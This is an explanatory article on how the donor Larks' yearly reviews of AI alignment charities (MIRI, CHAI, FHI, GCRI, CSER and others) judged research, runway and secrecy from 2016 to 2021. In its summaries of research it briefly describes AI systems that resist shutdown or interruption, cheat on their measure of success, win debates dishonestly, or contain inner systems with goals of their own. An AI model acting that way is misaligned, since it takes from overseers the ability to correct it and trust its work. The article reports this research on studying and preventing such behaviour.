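# How Larks' AI alignment charity reviews changed their judgments, 2016–2021

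## What the reviews were and how they judged charities

AI alignment is the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. It is central to AI safety, the wider effort to keep such systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. In the 2010s, a small number of charities and university institutes worked on alignment, funded by a few large grant-makers and by smaller private donors. From 2016 to 2021, one of those donors, who worked in finance and wrote under the pen name Larks, published a yearly review of these groups' research to help other donors choose between them.

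The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their donations and careers to do as much good as possible. Later editions also appeared on LessWrong, a related forum where AI is a major topic. Larks compared the work to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and of securities analysts, who study companies to help investors decide where to put their money. Larks wrote for people who had already chosen AI risk as their cause and did not argue that it deserved money more than other causes did.

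These are the organisations that matter most for the donation decisions:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley charity known for mathematical work on alignment.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford University institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with research on AI and on other threats to humanity's survival.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell founded it in 2016, and much of its work concerns how machines can learn what people value.
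- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a very small group that studies AI alongside nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, covers a similar spread of risks on a larger budget.
- AI Impacts is a small Berkeley group that works on strategic questions, above all when advanced AI might arrive.
- Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, tested whether people and machines could answer hard questions by breaking them into small, explicit steps.
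- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports academic groups such as CHAI and FHI.
- Open Philanthropy was the large grant-maker that funded MIRI, CHAI and FHI in these years.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools small donors' money and lets appointed managers choose the grants.

Larks also reviewed the safety research of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not as places to send a donation.

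A typical edition covered each organisation in turn, with a short description, a paragraph on each notable paper and a note on finances. It also included an essay on method, much of which carried over from year to year, and a conclusion with Larks' donation decision. In 2018 Larks added several groups and examined CHAI in detail for the first time. In 2019 Larks tagged every paper by topic and added a section on funds that allocate money on donors' behalf. By 2021 Larks' stated aim was that a reader who had ignored the field all year could choose a charity about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers.

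Larks showed most of the organisations a draft before publication. FHI asked not to be included in the 2017 comparison. After the 2018 edition came out, BERI asked Larks to delete its section, and Larks reluctantly did so.

Larks had little earlier work to build on for the first edition. Open Philanthropy had reviewed MIRI and granted it $500,000, but Larks complained that the write-up never compared MIRI with an alternative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had explained publicly why he gave to MIRI, but Larks thought his choice was little evidence of whether MIRI or FHI was better, since he could hardly give to his own employer.

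### From papers to a verdict

For each edition, Larks first read papers from roughly December to November. These dates let Larks publish in the giving season at the end of the year without leaving out a month of research. Larks then asked what each paper contributed, for example whether it changed the strategic picture or made progress on a problem that the builders of a very capable AI would have to solve.

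Larks generally gave technical results more credit than strategy papers, arguing that a theorem adds to earlier theorems, whereas a new introduction to the field tends to replace the last one. Technical work also impresses mainstream AI researchers, and Larks believed that progress depended on persuading them. Larks gave little credit for conferences, lobbying and popular outreach, partly because nobody could tell whose efforts had caused the growing interest in AI safety. Larks thought policy campaigns aimed at the general public probably did harm, by turning researchers against regulation and its advocates. A donor who disagreed would have had reason to discount the rankings, especially CSER's, since outreach was much of its work.

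Larks admitted being least able to judge the technical papers, which were the ones Larks valued most. Larks did not generally check proofs, trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly, and said the mathematics in several papers was hard to follow.

Larks also considered replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else would have done the same work anyway. If a car company will solve a problem in order to sell cars, a charity that solves it first achieves little beyond getting the solution slightly sooner. Larks therefore gave extra credit to research that only people worried about AI risk would do. This often conflicted with another consideration, which was whether experiments could test the work. Work on the safety of existing machine-learning systems gets quick feedback from experiments, but ordinary AI researchers are fairly likely to do it themselves. Abstract work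 on how future, superintelligent systems would reason is much harder to replace, but donors have to trust theoretical arguments that no experiment has yet tested.

In the 2016 review, Larks was more confident that FHI's research would prove useful than MIRI's, because it addressed the problem more directly, and thought AI might well develop in a way that made MIRI's programme irrelevant. But Larks also believed that nobody else would take up MIRI's work if MIRI stopped, and so leaned towards MIRI while supporting both.

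Larks then weighed each charity's output for the year against its spending, without a formula, and described the weighing as subjective. There is no unit of AI risk averted comparable to the years of life that GiveWell can estimate for a health charity. But the budgets differed so much that even a rough comparison could matter. GCRI spent about $117,000 in 2017, while MIRI spent about $1.9 million. In 2018 Larks preferred GCRI to CSER because GCRI had spent about $140,000 that year, against a CSER budget of around $1 million, and it was not clear that GCRI had produced less in total.

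The ratio of a charity's output to its budget measures average cost-effectiveness, but a donor would rather know what the next dollar will achieve. Open Philanthropy had tried to estimate this in its review of MIRI by concentrating on papers by recent hires, since new money pays for new staff. Larks thought this was probably a mistake and compared it to a problem in investing. A company can buy growth in new lines of business while its core business declines, and a charity can likewise hire productive newcomers while its founders get less done. Looking at the whole organisation's output would reveal the founders' decline.

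The reply is fair, but a tiny group's good average may still depend on a founder willing to work for very little. Larks recognised this problem too. When GCRI wanted to expand from $140,000 a year to about $500,000, Larks warned that small organisations often become less productive as they grow.

### Why organisations, and why not new ones

A donor who admires a paper could pay its author directly. Larks considered this in 2016 but decided against it, mainly because judging organisations keeps them accountable. Larks also argued that if only the researcher's skill matters, it makes little difference which organisation gets the money, as long as they would all hire roughly the same people. If they would hire different people, the donor still has to judge which organisation hires better.

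Larks loosened this position in 2018 and announced a plan to also pay some individual researchers for useful work they had already done. There would be no application process, and the donor would not risk paying for research that never appeared.

Judging charities by past output favours established groups. Larks accepted this bias, arguing that charities should raise money as start-ups do, first from people who know the founders well and from the public only once they have results that strangers can check. In 2016, CHAI had just launched with more than $5 million and had no record as an institution. Larks wished it luck and proposed to look again once it had spent some of the money, reasoning that if that much funding produced no research, a little more was unlikely to help.

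Larks pointed out a gap in the argument. A group might need a minimum sum to assemble a critical mass of talent, and the last donation needed to reach that sum would then be very valuable. The argument also depends on the well-connected early donors choosing sensibly. In 2019 Larks doubted that they did, and worried that funders in the San Francisco Bay Area backed people who seemed brilliant and so gave too much money to good talkers and their own friends. Larks thought even insiders should give more attention to results.

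### Runway

The last step was to ask how urgently a charity needed the money. Larks estimated its runway, meaning how long it could operate on the money it already held or had been promised. The 2018 version was:

runway = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

The formula subtracts committed funding from the budget to allow for income that is already on its way. A charity with $2 million in hand, a $2 million budget and $1 million a year in committed funding has a runway of two years. Without the subtraction, it would have one. But the formula can count a promised grant twice, once in the numerator and once in the committed funding subtracted in the denominator. From 2019, Larks dropped the subtraction and divided cash and pledged funding by the next year's budget.

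| Organisation | 2019 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $9.35m ÷ $6.8m = 1.4 years | $13.38m ÷ $6.5m = 2.1 years |
| CHAI | $4.65m ÷ $2.15m = 2.2 years | $3.892m ÷ $2.2m = 1.8 years |
| GCRI | $0.31m ÷ $0.25m = 1.2 years | $0.6m ÷ $0.4m = 1.5 years |

Larks treated these figures as only suggestive. In 2018 Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted more than a year of runway and, in later editions, of those that wanted much more than 18 months. A charity with a year's money in December, plus whatever it raises that month, can last until it fundraises again the following winter. Idle reserves could otherwise fund research, and a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors that its work is good.

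In 2018 Larks argued that if donors tolerate less runway than a cautious charity wants, the charity will slow its spending to make the money last. Donors will then see a smaller budget and decide that it needs smaller reserves, and the cycle will repeat until the charity has shrunk to nothing and its funding has gone to groups that spend faster. Larks counted this in favour of donors' impatience. This reasoning depends on charities being able to hire with a year's money, which some cannot do. The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy group at Oxford, told Larks that university rules required it to have the full cost of a four- or five-year contract in hand before it could hire anyone.

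In practice, runway seems to have been a secondary consideration. In 2019, CHAI had the longest runway of the three and still received a donation, while MIRI, with about ten months less, did not.

### The decisions

Larks printed each year's decision in rot13, a simple cipher that replaces every letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that MIRI becomes ZVEV. Anyone can decode the text by applying the cipher again. Larks used it so that readers could go through the evidence and reach their own view before seeing the author's.

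Decoded, the decisions from 2016 to 2020 were as follows.

| Edition | Where Larks planned to give |
|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI; a smaller donation to GCRI |
| 2017 | Significant donations to MIRI and GCRI; a much smaller one to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI, plus individual researchers for past work; nothing to MIRI |
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund; nothing to MIRI |
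| 2020 | A significant donation to CHAI; the Long-Term Future Fund; probably BERI; nothing to MIRI |

These were intentions, and Larks attached no dollar amounts to them. Larks dropped MIRI in 2018, after it decided to keep most of its research private. Larks gave to GCRI four years running, warned in 2019 that its output had fallen, and did not mention it in the 2020 decision. In 2021 Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation under review.

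### Surveys after 2021

Other people continued to survey the field, but for a different purpose. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from 2022, lists Larks' yearly review among earlier overviews. Its entries describe a team's problem, approach and rough size, such as about ten people for one project on truthful AI. This helps researchers see who is trying what, but donors would still have to find out what each team costs and whether it needs money. The later "shallow reviews" of the field are also not mainly meant to direct donations.

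## MIRI: judging research that outsiders could not read

Larks donated to MIRI for many years before stopping in 2018, and still thought it had good people. But once MIRI kept most of its research private, outside donors had much less evidence for judging its work.

### 2016: a strong year for papers

Researchers in MIRI's main programme, called agent foundations, looked for places where existing theories of reasoning and decision-making fail, and tried to fix them. Much of the 2016 work dealt with self-reference, such as how to describe an agent intelligent enough to think about itself. Larks considered this kind of abstract research the hardest to replace, and thought few people outside MIRI would have done it, even among those worried about AI.

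The standout paper was *Logical Induction*, by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. Standard probability theory offers no way to decide how confident to be in an unproved mathematical statement, because it assumes that people already know every consequence of their beliefs. *Logical Induction* sets degrees of belief like prices in a market for bets on such statements, and proves that many properties of good reasoning follow if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Larks valued the result partly because other researchers could build proofs on it long before anyone had a practical version.

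Larks named five papers as the most valuable of 2016. MIRI had produced two of them, *Logical Induction* and Andrew Critch's proof that programs with limited computing power can reason about one another well enough to cooperate. MIRI also got part of the credit for a third paper, on agents that can learn to predict each other, though its lead author had worked elsewhere.

Larks was less pleased that MIRI planned to spend more time on machine learning. Mainstream researchers could do that work, and it seemed to be outside MIRI's expertise. A year later, Larks was relieved to find that MIRI's published research had hardly shifted toward machine learning.

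### 2017: research posts without papers

When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on agentfoundations.org, a forum for technical discussion. Some of these posts described a problem and its solution. The problem was how agents in a game can hold stable models of one another when each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

Larks found the posts interesting but did not yet give MIRI credit for them, because they looked like work in progress and Larks credited most organisations only for finished work. Judged by papers alone, 2017 was "something of a 'down year'" for MIRI after 2016. A donor who also counted the posts would have found MIRI much more productive, and possibly speeding up.

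Larks anticipated that MIRI could reply that academic publishing is slow and inefficient, and that MIRI existed partly to do what universities cannot. But Larks insisted only on papers that a stranger could find and read, not on peer review. Without such papers, potential donors could not judge the research and newcomers would struggle to enter the field. Larks warned that if MIRI continued this way, it might produce a lot of valuable work that outsiders were less and less able to follow.

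Several of the papers that MIRI did publish in 2017 mainly explained older results. One was an easier account of *Logical Induction*, and two others restated ideas about decision theory that MIRI had been developing for years. Larks thought clearer explanations were useful but less impressive than new discoveries.

The new results were also hard to judge when they were published. A paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements seemed impressive to Larks, who admitted to not really understanding it. Larks was better able to argue with a paper by Critch, who had studied two parties with different beliefs who must agree on a single AI to serve them both. If each party evaluates the deal using its present beliefs, the efficient bargain makes the AI increasingly favour whichever party's beliefs turn out to be more accurate. Larks liked the paper but took this conclusion as a reason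 to reject the assumption that the parties would rely on their present beliefs. Larks argued that a sensible person would want the AI to learn about the world and use that knowledge on their behalf, not conclude that they were a fool and ignore them.

Larks still planned a significant donation to MIRI, describing its research as a long-shot bet on one view of how AI would develop, but also as basically irreplaceable. One commenter on the review had also given to MIRI that year, after a good experience of working there, which most donors did not have.

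### 2018: nondisclosure-by-default

In November 2018 MIRI announced a policy of nondisclosure-by-default, under which "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. It would usually do so only when it expected a specific benefit to safety. About a year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI would do secret research largely in addition to its existing programmes, and had not expected nearly all of those programmes to become secret.

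Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, explained the policy in the post announcing it. He worried that a better basic understanding of intelligent systems might also help people build powerful AI sooner. He thought researchers would avoid some ideas if they had to consider the dangers of publishing every new one. MIRI also now wanted to focus on solving the problem and put less effort into explaining its progress to others.

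Larks took these reasons seriously and made a similar argument, that researchers who expect to have to disclose their work may avoid the risky subjects that most need study, much as business people no longer put sensitive information in emails. Larks added that if secret research was a necessary step towards safe AI, somebody would have to do it, and it was not clear that anyone was much better placed than MIRI.

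According to Larks, MIRI published almost nothing in 2018 except a few explanatory pieces and a debate. Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski wrote a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Larks found it very intuitive but thought little of it would be new to readers of MIRI's earlier work. In the debate, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, challenged a proposal by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, to build a capable AI system by combining many weaker ones. Yudkowsky doubted that the combined system would be aligned even if its parts were.

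### The donor's dilemma

Larks saw harm in funding only published work, which gives researchers a reason to publish results that might be dangerous, but also in accepting assurances that secret work is important, which can let charlatans deceive donors. Larks even wondered whether it was wise to publicise that somebody was doing secret research.

MIRI's silence also had several possible explanations, which an outsider could not have told apart. The researchers might have found something valuable and dangerous, or failed to produce anything worth publishing. They might have decided, as Larks put it, that "it is fun to fool ourselves into thinking we have exciting secrets", or they might have been doing something bad and wanted to avoid being caught. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these.

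A small calculation shows why this matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that a research group is productive. If the group is free to publish, a productive group might let a year pass without a paper 20% of the time, and an unproductive group 80% of the time. After a silent year, the donor's confidence should fall to about 27%:

(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

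Now suppose that the group has a nondisclosure policy, and that productive and unproductive groups are equally likely to stay silent under it, say 90% of the time. The donor's confidence stays where it was:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60

The objection to funding MIRI was therefore that evidence was missing. Its silence did not in itself show that it had failed. A donor might still have grown more doubtful if unproductive groups are more likely to keep their research private. But MIRI had given a plausible reason for doing so, and it had a good record from the years when it published.

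Even a donor whose confidence in MIRI stayed at 60% could reasonably have moved their money elsewhere, because other groups were still publishing and a good paper could raise the donor's confidence in them. MIRI's older papers also became less relevant as the organisation changed. Its annual spending roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2020, to $7.5 million, so by 2020 donors were using papers from a small group to judge a much larger one.

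Secrecy could also make it harder to recruit people to the field, even if the hidden research was excellent. Larks believed that the field grew when researchers solved interesting problems in public, because their success gave it prestige and attracted talented people. If MIRI hid its best work, the whole field might look unproductive to people deciding whether to join it.

### Could anyone vouch for the secret work?

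Larks considered three ways for a donor to support secret research without relying on blind trust.

Researchers of exceptional moral character could do research that outsiders could not read, provided donors understood their moral code and trusted them to follow it. Larks did not think MIRI's staff met this standard. Larks thought the same of many other organisations, so this counted against MIRI only for people who had expected better of it than of the others. Even meeting this very high standard would not have been enough, because honest researchers can overestimate their own work.

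Alternatively, large donors could read the secret research and decide whether it deserved support. Small donors could then rely on their approval, or MIRI could do without small donors. This seems the most practical of the three ideas, since someone with money at stake would see the results without MIRI making them public. But Larks knew of no such arrangement, and joked that if one existed, it was reassuring that MIRI had kept it secret so well. Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to MIRI in 2017, but largely because a reviewer admired *Logical Induction*, which was public.

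Larks also asked whether donors could rely on MIRI's employees to expose wrongdoing while keeping dangerous results secret, but did not develop the idea. Employees might well report fraud, but they would have no wrongdoing to report if everyone was working sincerely on a programme that was making no progress. For a donor choosing between research groups, the risk of funding such a programme was at least as important as the risk of fraud.

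With none of these safeguards in place, Larks decided not to donate to MIRI, mainly because of its lack of disclosure. Larks also noted that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other group, except perhaps FHI. Larks acknowledged that MIRI had been very generous with its time in trying to explain its work. These conversations could help Larks understand MIRI's aims, but they were no substitute for seeing the results.

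The decision did not resolve the dilemma. If every donor had followed Larks, MIRI would have faced the pressure to publish that Larks thought could be dangerous. In the 2020 edition, Larks described the problem again in almost the same words and offered no new solution.

### 2019 and 2020: no donation

*2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* used the same method as before, but nondisclosure made it very difficult to apply to MIRI, and Larks again planned no donation. Other donors were more willing to trust MIRI. In its 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) thanked them for helping it double its alignment research team in two years and asked for another $1 million to keep growing.

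In 2020 Larks wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong. Larks considered Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI a great success and the first post of its kind. Garrabrant had also published *Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical way of describing which parts of the world count as agents making choices. But Larks could not endorse funding a large organisation that had gone many years without giving tangible evidence of its progress.

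Larks' survey of MIRI's public work was incomplete too. A commenter on the 2021 edition asked why Larks had twice left out infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents can learn when none of their hypotheses fully matches reality. Its main author, Vanessa Kosoy, was affiliated with MIRI, and MIRI had named it alongside *Cartesian Frames* as its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks conceded it probably belonged in the review. Including it would have made MIRI's public record for 2020 look better, but donors would still have learned nothing about the secret research that took up most of MIRI's effort.

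### The secret programme ends

On 25 December 2020 Larks added a note to that year's review. MIRI had just announced that it was changing direction significantly, because its main line of research since 2017 was making little progress, and that some staff would leave. Larks had not had time to absorb the news and could not tell how much of its next phase MIRI would disclose.

The note misidentified the research as agent foundations. In its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI said it was disappointed with the new research directions it had begun in 2017, a separate and mostly secret programme. Garrabrant's work on agent foundations continued. Larks described the change correctly in the 2021 edition and also reported that most of MIRI's engineers had left as the programme wound down.

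Larks' opinion of MIRI barely changed, even when the secret research programme failed, because Larks had given the programme little credit while it ran. The outcome gives some support to this caution, since MIRI's own leaders found the research disappointing. It does not show that MIRI misled anyone. Ambitious research often fails, and MIRI announced this failure itself, which counts against the more sinister explanations for its silence. But for about two years, donors could not see that progress was slow or judge for themselves whether the research was worth continuing.

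MIRI kept its nondisclosure-by-default policy after the programme ended, and Larks still found the organisation very difficult to evaluate. But in 2021 Larks praised one of its public results as excellent. Garrabrant had found a new way to work out which events come before others by studying how a set of possibilities breaks down into independent factors. His method might let researchers do this without starting from a diagram of causes and effects, which is how they usually represent such relationships.

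Larks was more puzzled by a published discussion in which Yudkowsky wished for a secret team of five good machine-learning researchers to try out ideas that would probably fail. Larks asked whether that didn't simply describe MIRI.

By then MIRI had little need for small donations. Large gifts of cryptocurrency had raised its cash and pledges to about $30 million, enough to fund it for roughly five years, and it ran no fundraiser in 2021.

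MIRI has since moved away from the research that Larks was trying to judge. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

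## CHAI, FHI and the company labs: judging by published work

MIRI published less and less, while other groups published more than Larks could read. To compare the organisations, Larks had to decide which work counted and which organisation deserved credit for it.

### Who got credit for a paper

Most safety papers had several authors, often at different organisations. Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's institution, because the first author has usually done most of the work. If an author belonged to both a university and a group focused on existential risk, Larks credited the group. If an author belonged to two such groups, Larks picked one. For example, Stuart Armstrong had ties to both FHI and MIRI, and Larks credited his papers to FHI. Larks acknowledged that someone might object that papers with outside co-authors bring new people into the field and perhaps deserve extra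 credit.

This system put CSER at a disadvantage. In 2018 its director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of describing AI development as a race, and it won a best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. But the first author was Stephen Cave, who led a neighbouring Cambridge centre, and Larks listed the paper under "other research". CSER's leaders had also spent a lot of time setting up Cave's centre, and CSER got no credit for that either in Larks' count of papers.

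Larks gave no credit for CSER's workshops, reasoning that a good workshop should lead to papers that outsiders could judge. Larks' preference for finished papers had counted against MIRI's posts in 2017, but it weakened over time. In 2018 Larks reviewed a series of CHAI posts and praised the *AI Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research by CHAI's Rohin Shah. By 2020 Larks was discussing forum posts alongside papers throughout the review. Larks would probably have rated MIRI's 2017 posts higher under these later standards.

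### CHAI

CHAI had no record to judge in 2016. By 2017 it had published several papers on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. If the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that shutting down is best, so it has a reason to allow it. Smitha Milli and colleagues studied the case where the owner makes mistakes, so a robot that always obeys will sometimes do the wrong thing.

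Larks thought both papers were good, but doubted that robots would become corrigible enough in this way. In a paper that Larks reviewed with MIRI's work, Ryan Carey had pointed out that a robot that starts with badly wrong assumptions about its owner's values may be so confident in them that it ignores the command to shut down. Larks found CHAI's team promising but did not donate in 2017, because CHAI was not looking for money.

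In 2018 Larks reviewed CHAI in detail for the first time. One CHAI paper addressed a problem that recent FHI work had made look much harder. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that an AI system cannot work out what people want from their behavior alone unless it already knows something about how they are irrational. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because it is almost always useless.

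Siddharth Reddy and colleagues at CHAI tried to get around this. Their system first used people's behavior in a task with a known goal to infer their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. It then used those beliefs to infer their goals in a new task. The paper included a trial with only 12 people, and the method needs at least one task where the goal is known. Larks was still pleased to see progress on the problem.

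Larks gave to CHAI that year, citing the quality and volume of its work and saying it needed money more than FHI did. Larks does not seem to have chosen CHAI because of any single paper. The 2018 edition called seven papers "excellent": two from FHI, two from OpenAI, and one each from DeepMind, the Global Priorities Institute and a team that had surveyed the public about driverless cars. None came from CHAI, though Larks also called Shah's newsletter "excellent".

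Larks gave to CHAI again in 2019. By 2020 CHAI's researchers and their academic associates were producing so much that Larks covered only the pieces that looked most relevant. Larks warned that this understated CHAI's output, since a small group that published one report would have all of its work reviewed. But the selection probably also made CHAI's average paper look better than it was, because Larks left out much of its work on topics other than existential risk. This makes CHAI's output hard to compare with its budget.

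In the 2020 edition, Larks recommended a very long survey by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. They argued that companies have a commercial reason to make one AI system obey one user, so researchers should pay more attention to situations with many systems and many people. In a separate essay, Critch argued that agent foundations and value learning, which Larks had long considered central, were not very useful for preventing human extinction. Larks called the analysis detailed and sophisticated, but thought Critch was too generous to work on nearer-term issues such as fairness.

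In 2020, Larks planned to donate a significant amount to CHAI, despite worrying that academic institutions can get distracted and that CHAI was losing Shah, a very strong contributor, to DeepMind. The 2021 edition again covered only a sample of CHAI's work. The sample included a simple model by Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell of an AI system whose instructions mention only some of the things people care about. Because resources are limited, the system gets more of those things by sacrificing the others.

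### FHI

Larks considered a paper by FHI's Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau one of the five most valuable of 2016. It was about how to interrupt an AI system while it is learning without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Larks was unsure how much the method achieved, because it did not seem to stop a system from predicting an interruption and trying to prevent it. But the researchers seemed to have a coherent plan, and Larks trusted that it made sense.

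Larks was disappointed that FHI was absent from the 2017 comparison, because it would have been a strong candidate for a donation. Larks still briefly praised some of its papers. In one, William Saunders and colleagues had people watch an AI system as it learned to play Atari games and block its disastrous moves. A second system learned to recognise such moves and took over the blocking. The researchers concluded that the method would not work for more complex problems, and Larks was impressed that they had published a negative result.

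Larks called both of Armstrong's main papers in 2018 excellent, and liked his design for a safe "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. A program checks some of the oracle's answers and deletes them before anyone can read them. The oracle earns rewards only for these answers, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating its readers. Larks pointed out that this works only for questions whose answers a program can check, and only if the oracle cannot fool the program.

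Larks was less impressed by Bostrom's paper on technologies that could destroy civilisation by default, and found little new in it. Larks gave FHI nothing in 2018, 2019 or 2020 because Larks thought it needed talented people more than money, not because of the quality of its research.

In 2020 Larks thought *The Precipice*, by FHI's Toby Ord, was probably now the best book on existential risk. Larks also reviewed work on the dangers of exploration by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who proved that an AI system guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy must try everything, and so will eventually fall into any trap in its environment. They then proposed a cautious system that defers to a human mentor when unsure.

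Cohen and colleagues developed a related idea in 2021, in a paper that Larks called excellent. Their system learns by imitating a person and keeps track of several plausible theories of how that person behaves. It takes each action at the lowest rate that any of those theories predicts, and asks for help the rest of the time. The team's forum post explained that the work addressed the danger that a trained system might contain another system with goals of its own. The paper never used the usual term for this, and Larks complained that this made its significance much harder to understand. A reader who followed Larks' early preference for papers over posts would have missed the purpose of the work.

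By then, FHI's AI governance group had left to become an independent organisation, and Oxford had barred the institute from raising money. Larks did not know why, and warned that the lack of explanation made FHI very difficult to assess. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. FHI's papers contained little sign of this trouble, because it came from the institute's relationship with the university.

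### The company labs

Starting with the first edition, Larks praised research from company labs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described safety problems that mainstream researchers could work on, such as how to stop an AI system from cheating on its measure of success. Larks called it arguably the best paper of the year. In 2017 Larks was glad to see about 95 papers on the problems it described.

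Larks' favourite paper of 2017 was possibly *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the behaviour they preferred. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training another system. This worked significantly better than Larks had expected, and versions of the method later became a standard part of training chatbots such as ChatGPT. That success makes the paper harder to judge by Larks' standards, because Larks gave less credit to safety research that also made AI more capable.

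In 2018 OpenAI researchers published two papers that Larks called excellent. Each proposed a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. In amplification, the approach that Yudkowsky had challenged, a person breaks a hard task into smaller ones, gets an AI system's help with each, and uses the combined result to train the system further. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which should favour honesty if lies are easier to refute than to defend.

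Two years later Beth Barnes and Christiano reported on their tests of debate. They found that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting ambiguous words, and added a form of cross-examination to force them to be consistent. Larks particularly liked their account of how they revised the rules as problems came up.

### Did Larks come to prefer labs and universities?

Larks moved from MIRI to CHAI between 2017 and 2018, which might suggest a loss of faith in abstract theory. The reviews give some evidence of a change in taste. Larks had at first thought that Christiano's ideas for training AI systems safely had little in common with mainstream machine learning, but in 2017, after seeing several practical papers on similar methods, began to consider the ideas a promising way to bring safety into the mainstream.

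But most of the evidence suggests that Larks' taste stayed much the same. Two of the five best papers in 2016 had authors at Google Brain or DeepMind, the same year that Larks gave most to MIRI. In 2018 Larks was still unsure how to weigh research on existing systems, such as CHAI's, against MIRI's theories about future ones. In 2020 Larks still called MIRI's work especially notable because it was so hard to replace.

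Larks' coverage changed much more. In 2016 Larks gave OpenAI a few lines and promised a longer section if the review proved useful. By 2018 Larks was covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and CHAI paper by paper, just as MIRI almost stopped publishing. Larks turned away from MIRI because of its secrecy, and never argued that CHAI's kind of research was better.

### GCRI and CSER: output and budget

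Larks could compare GCRI and CSER more directly, because both studied several kinds of catastrophe and mostly wrote about strategy.

In 2016 GCRI spent about $170,000. Its director, Seth Baum, published a paper arguing that people should avoid describing AI development as an arms race. The paper significantly influenced Larks' thinking. CSER had announced its founding in 2012 but had no research on its website. Larks encouraged it to post its work without waiting for peer review.

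Ó hÉigeartaigh replied a year later that this was unfair. He had been CSER's only employee, working part-time, until its first researcher arrived in autumn 2015. Most of the other researchers started in mid-2016, and then had to learn a new field and get their papers through peer review. He expected 2018 to be a better guide to CSER's normal output, with more to come in 2019. This answers the complaint about CSER's early years well, but it does not explain why CSER could not have posted drafts. Ó hÉigeartaigh also twice urged donors to support GCRI, praising how much it had done on a very small budget.

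GCRI's spending fell by almost a third in 2017, after its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended, but it kept publishing a lot. Larks estimated that a little under half of CSER's budget of about £750,000 went to AI. CSER's researchers had begun to publish on decision theory, but Larks could not see what one of the papers had to do with AI safety. The next year Larks read a follow-up and realised that both papers were probably about how agents reason about their own choices, a problem MIRI was studying.

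Larks did not calculate a cost per paper. Dividing each group's spending by the number of works that Larks described gives a crude estimate:

| Group and year | Spending or budget | Works described | Cost per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRI, 2018 | $140,000 | 9 | $16,000 |
| CSER, 2018 | $1 million | 8 | $125,000 |
| GCRI, 2020 | $300,000 | 4 | $75,000 |
| CSER, 2020 | $1.1 million | 10 | $110,000 |

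The 2018 figures support Larks' preference for GCRI, but they leave out some of CSER's work. After the review appeared, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed 14 more publications from the same period. Including them all would cut CSER's cost to about $45,000 per work, still nearly three times GCRI's. That count overstates CSER's relevant output, since other institutions led several of the papers and some concerned wildlife. But CSER's list also included a popular book and a modification of the computer game *Civilization V*, which a simple count measures poorly.

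Larks also had doubts about GCRI. Baum had done most of its work in 2018, and the AI researcher Adam Gleave, who had donated to it, advised it to publish fewer and better papers. GCRI told Larks other things in confidence that may have affected the verdict, so even this comparison did not rest entirely on published work.

By 2020 GCRI had more than doubled its spending, but Larks described fewer than half as many of its works. Larks had feared this would happen if GCRI grew, though four papers in one year are too few to prove that fear right. Larks thought CSER had become significantly more productive and focused, but did not express regret in print for having been "quite harsh" on it before.

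### Counting citations

For 2020 Larks added figures from Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's database of safety research. Riedel and Deibel had counted citations to each organisation's work from 2016 to 2020, treating technical papers separately from work on strategy, governance and forecasting.

CHAI came second for technical work, and Larks put both MIRI and OpenAI third. FHI was far ahead of everyone else for non-technical work. GCRI came second there, ahead of CSER, despite a much smaller budget. This supports Larks' earlier view of GCRI, though CSER's researchers had started later, so their papers had less time to attract citations.

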